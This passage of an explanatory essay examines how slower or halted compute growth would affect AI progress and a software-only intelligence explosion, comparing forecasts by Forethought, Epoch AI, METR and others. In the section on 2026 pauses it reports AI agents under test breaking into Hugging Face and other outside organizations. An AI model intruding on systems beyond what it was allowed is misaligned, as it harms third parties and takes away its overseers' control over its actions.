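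| Fully | 25% | 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half | 37.5% | 62.5% | 19 months | 7 months |
| Not at all | 50% | 75% | 16 months | 4 months |

In the middle row, half of algorithmic progress slows with compute and the other half continues as before. The delay ranges from four months to a year across the rows, although compute slows equally in all of them. A horizon 64 times longer would take twice as long to reach in each case, so each delay would double.

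The table assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts at once. In practice it lags, because researchers still have to put ideas they have already tested into new models. Whitfill and colleagues think the adjustment is half complete within months. If it took six months to get halfway, the 12-month delay in the top row would shrink to about eight months.

A company could also reduce the slowdown by moving chips from experiments to training. Suppose training uses 10% of its research compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, and the company raises that to 20%. Training compute doubles, while experiment compute falls by only a ninth. Under Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, the horizon eventually becomes about 30% longer than it would have been, equal to about six weeks of progress at the four-month doubling rate. But the company can't keep doing this, because it would run out of compute for experiments.

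The effect on a leading company would be smaller if it kept gaining market share. If growth in the world's stock of compute fell from 2.25x to 1.5x a year but the leader kept gaining share at the rate Dean assumed, the leader's compute growth would fall from 3.4x to 2.25x a year. The logarithm of its growth rate would fall by a third instead of a half, and the delays in the table would be about 6, 4 and 2.5 months.

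### If compute stopped growing

The AI Futures Model estimates that experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort behind algorithmic progress, and human labor for the rest. In the example above, that split would make the delay about nine months.

It also gives results for a complete stop in compute growth. With settings close to Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, AI fully automates coding in 2030 and reaches superintelligence 16 months later. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, full automation of coding moves to 2039, so the progress remaining at that point takes about four times as long. Superintelligence follows more than five years later.

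The delay depends heavily on when compute stops growing. If it stops at the start of 2029 instead, coding automation arrives in March 2031, only about a year late. The delay is shorter because by 2029 companies have far more chips and the milestone is closer. The takeoff that follows still takes about three times as long, four years instead of 16 months.

A stop in compute growth also takes years to have its full effect on software progress. The company keeps running experiments on the chips it has, and falls behind only because it lacks the additional ones it would have bought. In a simplified version of the calculation, without automation, software progress averages roughly half its normal rate over the first 12 years and eventually drops to about 30%.

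These results depend on survey answers and guesses about how much experiments matter, so the dates are much less certain than they look. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI will help design better chips, work that having more chips would speed up.

A gradual slowdown in compute growth delays AI progress much less. In METR's simpler model, which has eight parameters compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x in 2030, with yearly growth falling slowly to 1.25x by 2058. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032. The model's author concluded that reasonable models would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

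He used "a wall" to mean several problems at once, such as slower growth in both compute and staff around 2030, no major new methods, and nothing new for companies to spend their resources on. He chose the parameters largely by educated guesswork. The most important were how quickly ideas become harder to find and how much better AI must get to automate more of the work.

The original *AI 2027* timelines model also included a slowdown. *Comments on AI 2027* notes that the model assumed that after 2028 compute would grow 2.35x a year and algorithms would improve 1.5x a year, which it described as half the earlier rates. The critic called this implausible. The forecaster who chose the figures admitted they were quick guesses, but replied that changing them would hardly affect the median date. That makes sense for a forecast in which the superhuman coder usually arrives before 2028, but the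 slowdown would matter more in a forecast with later dates.

*Slowdown After 2028* considers a much longer slowdown. It argues that without a transformative commercial success, companies can't keep increasing spending at the current pace beyond about 2029, and repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. It also predicts that natural text for training will run out around the time spending growth slows. If so, AI progress would slow more than estimates based on compute alone suggest.

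### A takeoff with a tenth of the compute

A company could also lose compute it already had, for example if its cloud providers went bankrupt or a government limited its chips. A modified version of the AI Futures Model suggests that a tenfold cut would make a takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

The estimate compares two companies that reach the same milestone. One keeps its compute and staff fixed from then on. The other cuts its compute by 90% and then keeps it fixed. Both divide their compute the same way between experiments, AI researchers and training. Because neither company's compute grows after the comparison begins, the result shows the effect of having less compute, not of slower growth in compute.

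The company with less compute keeps its best model, so its abilities don't fall. But it can train only a tenth as fast, so at first its progress is ten times slower. Its pace partly recovers as it keeps discovering better algorithms, which get more out of each FLOP. This research also slows, but by less than ten times, because a tenth of the experiments can still test more than a tenth of the best ideas.

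Suppose the cut divides research effort by *r*, and let *b* measure how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once both companies' progress has settled down, the slowdown is approximately:

*N* = *r*^(1/(1+*b*)) × 10^(*b*/(1+*b*))

If *r* is 2.5, the AI Futures Model's rough figure for a tenfold change in experiment compute, and *b* is 1, the slowdown is fivefold. If improvements barely get harder to find, *b* is near zero and the slowdown approaches 2.5-fold. If they get harder very quickly, *b* is large and better algorithms can't make up for the missing chips, so the slowdown approaches tenfold.

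The simulations treat AI development as one continuous training run that companies can always improve. But some new methods require training a model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute. The simulations leave out this delay, so a real cut in compute would probably slow a company somewhat more than in the simulations.

The calculation also assumes that research responds to compute in the same way across the whole tenfold range, which nobody has tested at an AI company. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast software is improving today. If the cut came two years before coding was fully automated, when human researchers would still be doing more of the work, the median slowdown would be about fivefold.

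## Could better software produce a fast takeoff without more compute?

It could, but only after AI does nearly all of AI research, and only if that research doesn't depend too heavily on experiments. Some estimates of the effect's strength imply a takeoff that speeds up on a fixed stock of chips, while others imply one that soon fades. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues can't settle the question because it assumes that a software-only takeoff won't happen.

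### More researchers on the same chips

Suppose a company has automated its research but can't get any more chips. Its AI researchers discover how to run themselves on half the computation, so the company can run twice as many of them, and the larger group finds the next improvement. Some discoveries make the researchers more capable instead of reducing the computation they need, which also helps. This is a software-only takeoff, which proponents of the idea usually call a software intelligence explosion.

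Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated a software-driven takeoff in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought, a research organization. They start with AI that could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labor rises 900-fold. They assume that the company's compute stays fixed after that and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

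Reaching that starting point may be hard. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the earlier period, when AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. More efficient AI gives a company more AI labor of the same ability, while more capable AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If a tenth of the work still needed people, research could go at most ten times faster, however many AI researchers the company ran.

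### Does progress speed up or fade?

Davidson and Houlden's answer depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (This *r* is unrelated to the one in the formula for a tenfold compute cut.) Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

To see why, suppose 1,000 AI researchers have done 1,000 researcher-years of work so far. A year later, the total has doubled to 2,000. What happens next depends on how much software improved during that year:

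| *r* | Improvement in software | Researchers the same chips can run | Time to double total effort again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | about 1,400 | 17 months |
| 1 | 2x | 2,000 | 12 months |
| 2 | 4x | 4,000 | 6 months |

The example is simplified, because a real company would add researchers continuously. It also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they would duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden account for this duplication with a second number, *p*, which is about 0.3 on their median assumptions. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before.

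They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and that the first AI researchers would make progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Like *AI 2027*, they attribute half of AI progress to software. Three years of ordinary AI progress is therefore worth six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. If *r* never changed, those would take:

| *r* | 1st doubling | 12th doubling | 24th doubling | All 24 |
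|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 days | 52 days | 9 months | 5.6 years |
| 1 | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 8 days | 5 days | 6 months |
| 2 | 11 days | 4 days | 1 day | 3.5 months |

If *r* is 0.6, the company completes the first few doublings very quickly, but all 24 take nearly as long as they would have at the old pace.

In the full model, *r* also falls over time, because software can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits. With their median values, *r* starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after about seven doublings, and the 24 doublings take around 11 months.

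With these values, progress hardly accelerates. The fastest doubling takes only about 13% less time than the first, so nearly all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. Davidson and Houlden put that jump anywhere between 2x and 32x. They based this estimate partly on interviews with five AI researchers. The researchers' answers implied a 10x speedup in software progress when the interviewer asked about the total, and 28x when the interviewer asked about each source separately. A difference that large suggests the researchers were mostly guessing.

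### Estimates of *r*

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also writing for Forethought, argued earlier in 2025 that *r* could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's estimate builds on that work. It starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and adjusts the result five times:

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency for each doubling of computer-vision researchers | 1.4 |
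| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Good ideas get scarcer by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The two upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate. Without them, it would be about 0.4 and the takeoff would fade. Adjusting upwards is well justified, because a more capable researcher is worth more than one that takes less compute to run, but the sizes of the adjustments are uncertain. Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2 for the first adjustment, a value between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

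They give *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a nearly 60% chance that it starts above 1. After running the model many times with different values, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. They also calculate a roughly 20% chance that the takeoff would be faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. They say they don't have much faith in the exact numbers.

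### Experiments need chips

If a company runs a hundred times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each has at most a hundredth as much compute for testing ideas. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson accepts that this is one of the strongest objections to a software-only takeoff.

Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a company gets from its inputs. Here the output is research effort, *F*, and the inputs are labor, *L*, and experiment compute, *E*:

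*F* = (*w* × *E*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight *w* sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a company with enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing its experiments more carefully, but if σ is below 1, extra researchers soon have too little compute to test their ideas.

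Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. Labor then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed:

| σ | Research effort with 100x labor | Research effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30x | no limit |
| 1 | 10x | no limit |
| 0.8 | 5x | 16x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |

When σ is 1, the formula becomes *E*^*w* × *L*^(1−*w*), and a hundredfold rise in labor multiplies effort by ten. Davidson and Houlden use this version and acknowledge that it is an important assumption.

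An elasticity slightly below 1 would still allow a large speedup. At 0.8, research could become up to 16 times faster. Beyond that, it could accelerate further only if new ideas became easier to find. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible. If ideas did become easier to find, a fixed group of human researchers would already be enough for an intelligence explosion.

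### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have bought a lot more compute for each researcher.

Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee. This puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, at about 2.6, which is high enough for a software-only takeoff.

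Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of FLOP. An experiment close to the scale of the best models in 2016 would be tiny by 2024, so more FLOP doesn't necessarily mean more useful experiments. They divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. On this measure, σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

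The two results differ because prices moved in opposite directions. Each FLOP got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment got more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which means they were buying more of a cheaper input if the input is FLOP, but paying more for an input they couldn't replace if it is experiments.

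The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it stayed constant. But if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they warn, because their assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance.

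Their first result also depends on their choice of data and method. It falls to 1.5 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the key threshold of 1.

The second result's near-zero elasticity seems too low. It implies that extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments. If so, and if the number of those experiments hardly grew, then research effort hardly grew either. Yet algorithms kept improving by perhaps 3x a year. That could happen only if ideas were not getting harder to find, which would be unusual for a technology.

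### The dispute between Forethought and Epoch AI

Davidson and Houlden similarly argue that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, and that growth in compute hasn't let companies run more of them because the leading models have grown too. If so, a fixed stock of chips would be less of a change from the past than it seems. They add that improvements made after the main training run depend much less on large experiments. They still lower *r* from 4 to 3 to allow for the lack of new compute.

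They also cite interviews by the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers thought their progress would slow by only 40% with a tenth of the compute. If that is right, labor matters much more than experiments. But the researchers were imagining an unfamiliar situation, and in the project's later model, a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces research effort by 60%.

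Another reply is that a low elasticity doesn't show how close a company is to its limit. A company with all of OpenAI's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person, could clearly more than double its progress by adding researchers. Yet the last row of the table, applied to this company, would imply that no number of extra researchers could do that. Compute has been growing faster than staff, so today's companies may also have fewer researchers than their chips could support.

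Researchers at or associated with Epoch AI think compute matters more. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give compute about two thirds of the weight among research inputs and labor about one third. An automated summary posted with their essay gives growth rates equivalent to about 3.7x a year for compute, 2.3x for labor and 3x for algorithmic efficiency. With these weights and growth rates, doubling both inputs slightly less than doubles efficiency. Doubling labor alone gives about a third of a doubling, so *r* is around 0.3.

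Davidson and Houlden's two upward adjustments would raise that to about 0.9, just below the threshold. Their adjustments for fixed hardware and scarcer ideas would then lower it to about 0.4. So the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give labor (a half or a third) and partly about whether progress in computer vision is a good guide to today's AI.

Spending data partly supports the two-thirds weight. If companies divide their budgets to get the most research for their money, an input's weight should equal its share of spending. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. But spending reflects what companies choose to buy at current prices, so it is weak evidence of what they could do with 900 times as much labor.

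Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who also wrote for Epoch AI, doubted that a software-only takeoff could improve algorithms by more than about tenfold, according to Davidson and Houlden. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would be more useful than further debate. For example, an AI company could give randomly chosen teams more or less compute and compare their results, but no company has published such a test.

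### Does a better algorithm need a bigger machine?

Fixed compute could also limit a takeoff by making new algorithms less useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved about 2.5x a year at the largest scale but only 1.5x at small scales. Some of the best methods are apparently useful only in very large training runs.

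Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, improving *A* from 25 to 100 makes the AI four times as capable. Further improvement in *A* has no effect until the company gets more chips.

They also give a reason to doubt this limit. Companies have been building ever larger machines, so their researchers had reason to look for methods that suit large machines. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers would look for methods that work better at a fixed size, as academics with small budgets already do. It isn't clear how many such methods exist.

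### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, estimated in September 2026 that AI's contribution to its own development was not yet enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

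They assume that companies get one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of research effort. For progress to accelerate without other inputs, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research productivity, which they calculate as a gain of about 15% per point. They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on Anthropic's results between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's best score rose 16 points in that period, and its engineers reported becoming about four times as productive. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become nearly twelve times as productive.

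The 9% figure is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' opinions of their own productivity and writing code is only part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4x to 2x, which would imply 2 to 4% per point.

But the 15% threshold may also be too high. It is based on algorithms improving 3x a year, the rate in data up to 2024. One newer estimate in the same paper is 10x. At that rate, if research effort grew no faster than before, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the reported 9%. So the loop is probably still too weak, but this is far from certain, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger.

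They also expect any acceleration to be uneven. Suppose an AI system uses half its compute on each of two processes, and AI researchers can improve only the first. Even if they reduced the compute it needs to zero, the system would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until someone improved the second process.

METR found a similar pattern when it tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but almost none after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run.

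### What the laboratories report

AI companies' own figures suggest that AI is doing much more of their research than it did in 2025. All of these are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues collected them from the companies' publications:

| Company | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4x as productive |
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about 8x as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
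| Anthropic | Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months |

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI can write long programs that nobody needs. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, because extra labor would make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments well. But Anthropic chose which decisions to compare and judged the results.

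OpenAI's figure shows that its staff find AI useful enough to spend scarce chips on it. But the share of compute used this way can't keep growing at that rate. To have grown 100-fold, it must have started below 1%, and it can't exceed 100%. Long before it reached that limit, the coding models would be taking chips from experiments. Even in *AI 2027*, experiments get 35% of the leading company's compute in late 2027.

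METR's November study of Anthropic is stronger evidence because outsiders did the analysis, though with heavy redactions. Its finding that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is compatible with what Cunningham and colleagues found. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, and AI can speed up research considerably without being able to keep it accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

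### What each side expects if compute stays flat

Both sides would expect progress to slow if compute stopped growing before AI could do most research. The pace would roughly halve at first under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions. AI assistance would then be too weak to prevent a further slowdown, according to Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate.

They would disagree about what happens if compute stopped growing just as AI automated the research. The table compares Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions with a version that changes only σ, to 0.5. In that version, 900 times as much labor only doubles research effort.

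| | Software doublings in the first year | In the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 4 | 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden's median (σ = 1) | about 24 | about 4 |
| Experiments limit research (σ = 0.5) | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 |

At the recent pace, growth in compute adds as much to progress as better software does, so four doublings of software on flat compute amount to half the usual progress. If experiments are the main limit, a company with fully automated research and no new chips would advance more slowly than AI companies do now. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, the company would instead make about three years of progress in the first year. Most of the burst would then be over, because software would be nearing its limits.

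## Would a slowdown in spending refute the fast scenarios or only postpone them?

If AI spending keeps growing quickly through 2028, the fast scenarios will gain only a little support. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, and heavy investment is compatible with that because companies can have good reason to build data centers for a technology that spreads slowly. Investors can also be wrong, as the buyers of British railway shares were in the 1840s.

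A slowdown would be stronger evidence, but how strong depends on why it happened.

### How much should spending change anyone's mind?

One way to weigh evidence is to ask how probable it would be if a scenario were true, and how probable if it were false. Suppose, using imaginary numbers, that a forecaster gives a fast takeoff by the early 2030s a 30% chance. She thinks rapid spending growth has an 80% chance of lasting through 2028 if the takeoff is coming, and a 50% chance if it isn't.

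| | Takeoff is coming | Takeoff isn't coming | Her new estimate of a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 30% × 80% = 24% | 70% × 50% = 35% | 24 / (24 + 35) = 41% |
| Growth slows | 30% × 20% = 6% | 70% × 50% = 35% | 6 / (6 + 35) = 15% |

Continued growth raises her estimate from 30% to 41%, while a slowdown halves it. These changes depend heavily on how likely she thinks continued growth would be without a takeoff. If she put that chance at 70%, continued growth would raise her estimate only to 33%, and a slowdown would lower it to 22%.

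Growth in 2027 alone would be even weaker evidence, because companies have already committed much of that year's spending. If she thought that growth was 95% likely with a takeoff coming and 90% likely without one, seeing it would raise her probability of a takeoff from 30% to 31%.

### Five causes of a slowdown

The 15% in the table is an average over every possible cause. The forecaster can do better by dividing her 20% and 50% chances of a slowdown among the causes. These figures are imaginary too:

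| Cause of the slowdown | Chance if a takeoff is coming | Chance if it isn't | Her new estimate of a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak customer demand | 3% | 28% | 4% |
| Credit crunch | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Late power or chips | 6% | 8% | 24% |
| More efficient AI | 3% | 3% | 30% |
| Deliberate pauses or laws | 4% | 3% | 36% |

A slowdown caused by weak demand would count most against the fast scenarios, because it would suggest that extra compute no longer produces AI that people will pay much more for. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2026), published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd explains how this could happen. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. Models might become superhuman at these but stay poor at the long, vaguely defined work that makes up much of most jobs. If coding is half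 of a software engineer's work, doing it ten times faster only roughly doubles the engineer's output. Once companies had automated the checkable tasks, AI revenue would stop growing, freely available models would catch up with the best ones, and investors would have less reason to fund the next generation.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative says that an AI system learning by trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafes before it could run a profitable one. Feedback is also slow in parts of AI research, such as choosing which problems to study. If spending slowed because AI's weakness at such work put off customers, the same weakness would probably hold back a takeoff.

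There is little sign of weak demand so far. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading developers' revenue is running at about $100 billion a year. It grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and 5.5x in 2026 through September.

Even if revenue stalled, the 4% in the table could be too low, because stalled revenue might have other causes. Organizations might be slow to adopt a very capable model, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or a developer might use its chips for research instead of selling their output, as OpenBrain increasingly does in *AI 2027*. The forecaster should lower her estimate by less if models are still getting better at research.

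A credit crunch would directly threaten the growth of compute, but it would be evidence about AI's abilities only if lenders had pulled out because AI had disappointed them. That possibility is why, in the example, a crunch is twice as likely without a takeoff. A crunch that began elsewhere, such as with a jump in government bond yields, would be almost no evidence either way. Chip rental prices would help tell these cases apart, since they would probably fall only if customers had lost interest.

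Late deliveries of power or chips would also slow the growth of compute, but they have no bearing on whether more compute makes AI more capable, or whether capable AI speeds up research. In the example, the forecaster multiplies 30% by 6% and 70% by 8%, which gives 1.8% and 5.6%. The first figure is 24% of the total, so a slowdown of this kind lowers her estimate only from 30% to 24%.

Her estimate falls only because she thinks money could overcome some shortages if a takeoff were near. Todd makes this point about electricity: companies could pay two or three times as much for it because it is such a small part of the cost of running AI. One could argue the opposite, that shortages are more likely when demand is growing very fast. If she thought delays in power or chips were equally likely whether or not a takeoff was near, her estimate would stay at 30%.

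The most drastic supply-side case is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. Todd cites a February 2025 forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. AI companies would still have their installed chips, and he thinks new American factories could restore supply within a couple of years. An invasion could severely delay a takeoff, but it wouldn't show whether AI can automate research.

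More efficient AI could reduce spending without slowing progress. Investors feared something like this when the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it had spent only about $6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, and Western AI shares crashed. GPT-4's final run had probably cost about $40 million. But the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling tenfold every two years, so a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $4 million by then. DeepSeek's figure was roughly on trend, and the large technology companies then increased their spending.

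If efficiency caused a slowdown, companies would buy fewer chips while their models kept improving at the usual pace. This would undermine the assumption that a takeoff needs ever more compute but strengthen the case that better software can produce one. The forecaster therefore leaves her estimate at 30%.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies or governments could also slow AI on purpose. Two leading developers did so briefly in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into outside organizations during tests, according to its *Improving our alignment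 and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The hyperscalers' spending kept growing fast during these pauses. A developer that stops one kind of training can use its chips for something else. A longer pause would reduce the size of training runs well before it reduced the stock of chips.

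The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* covers only a world without such slowdowns. If governments stopped large training runs in 2027, nobody would learn whether that forecast was right. The forecaster's 36% is her probability of a takeoff if development went ahead. It rises slightly because OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their models did things that less capable ones could not. Other restrictions are weaker evidence for a takeoff. Texans who object to data centers because of electricity prices, for example, would object whether or not a takeoff was near.

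A pause might delay a takeoff by less than the pause's own length. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord accepts that compute could accumulate during a ban, leaving many developers just below the forbidden level and ready to race when it ended. He still prefers a moratorium, which stays in force until society decides to lift it, to a pause that ends automatically. A long moratorium could become normal and discourage speculative investment, so it might come close to preventing a takeoff rather than only postponing it.

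### Why a delay could be more than a delay

A slowdown would postpone the fast scenarios only if AI later reached the same point. Todd, Vladimir Nesov and Ord have each given reasons to doubt that it would.

Todd argues that a breakthrough is most likely while the inputs to AI research are growing fastest, which is now. He estimates that the compute available for training and running AI is growing 3x a year. AI chips already take up about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so their share can double only once more. From 2029, the supply of ASML's machines might then limit growth in chip production to 20% a year. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5x a year. The supply of researchers is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and it can't grow tenfold many more times. Todd thinks that if growth in both inputs slowed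 sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

Nesov reaches a similar conclusion from cost. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems is rising 3.55x a year and their cost 2.35x. If that continued, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he finds just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he doubts anyone would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If budgets stopped growing, computing power would rise only as fast as chips delivered more of it per dollar, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take about another 22 years. A commenter on the essay expects growth of about 1.56x a year, because manufacturers would still increase production, which would shorten the wait to about 17 years.

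Ord likewise expects these one-off gains, from bigger budgets and a larger share of chip production, to run out. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

An imaginary example shows what these arguments do and don't establish. Suppose each doubling of compute brings a 10% chance of the decisive breakthrough:

| Growth in compute | Yearly chance of a breakthrough | Chance within four years | Time to reach a 49% chance |
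|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 15% | 49% | 4 years |
| 1.5x a year | 6% | 22% | 11 years |

Slower growth cuts the yearly chance by more than half, but the total is still 49%, accumulated over 11 years instead of four. The total falls only if growth ends before the 11 years are up, or if the world changes so much in the meantime that the old scenario no longer applies.

The yearly chance should also fall if companies increase compute a thousandfold and still have no superhuman coder, because the task is then probably harder than they thought. Ord says that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, researchers may need new concepts. This inference requires companies to have actually built the larger systems, so a credit crunch in 2027 that kept them from doing so would leave the question open.

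Published forecasts already include a fall of this kind. Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, describes a distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides it by American presidential terms, and his figures imply the following yearly chances:

| Period | Chance that such AI arrives | Yearly chance, if it has not arrived earlier |
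|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | about 10% |
| Later or never | 24% | – |

Even one of the best-known advocates of short timelines expects the yearly chance to drop by about a third after 2032. Todd roughly splits the odds into 40% for a transformation in the next few years, 30% for a later one by 2036 and 30% for everything else. If the first period ends with 2029, the yearly chance falls from about 15% to 11%. He warns that his figures can move by 25 percentage points from day to day, so this drop is well within his uncertainty.

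### Existing chips and a later recovery

Supporters of a software-only takeoff can accept that compute will grow more slowly and still expect a fast takeoff. In their view, a slowdown matters only if it comes before AI has automated research, and even after a slump a company would probably have more chips than it has today.

Before automation, better software would also soften the slowdown. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* points out that algorithmic improvements make compute go about 3x further each year, while hardware improves 1.4x. If AI investment stayed flat as a share of the economy, effective compute (the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms) would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. Todd puts its recent growth at 12x a year, or tenfold in about 11 months, so tenfold gains would continue at a little under 60% of their recent pace.

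This reply assumes that algorithms would keep improving as fast as before. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth. If raw compute grew 1.4x a year instead of 4x, algorithms would then improve about 1.3x a year instead of 3x, and a tenfold increase in effective compute would take nearly four years. The real figure is probably between 1.6 and four years, with AI's help in research moving it closer to 1.6.

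The effects of a spending slowdown would take time to appear. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its pace. He expected a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, and a takeoff could begin in that interval.

Spending could also recover. If compute grew 1.5x a year for two years and then returned to 3x, it would rise 2.25-fold during the slump instead of ninefold. It would then stay about 15 months behind its old path, which would be a postponement in the ordinary sense. Chipmakers might also lower their prices in a slump. The same commenter thought that losing most of Nvidia's profit margin would cut the cost of a data center with its chips by 30 to 60%. Nesov replied that this would help only once and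 would take less than three years off his 22.

A long postponement would produce a different scenario. If transformative AI arrived by 2028, Ord would expect something like *AI 2027*, with a reckless company setting off self-improvement. By 2035, a burst bubble might have ruined today's leading developers, and China might have overtaken the United States in chipmaking or invaded Taiwan. Unemployment from AI might have led voters to demand strict controls. Recovery from the railway and telecom crashes was slow, so a slump in AI spending could last longer than two years.

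### When does "postponed" become an excuse?

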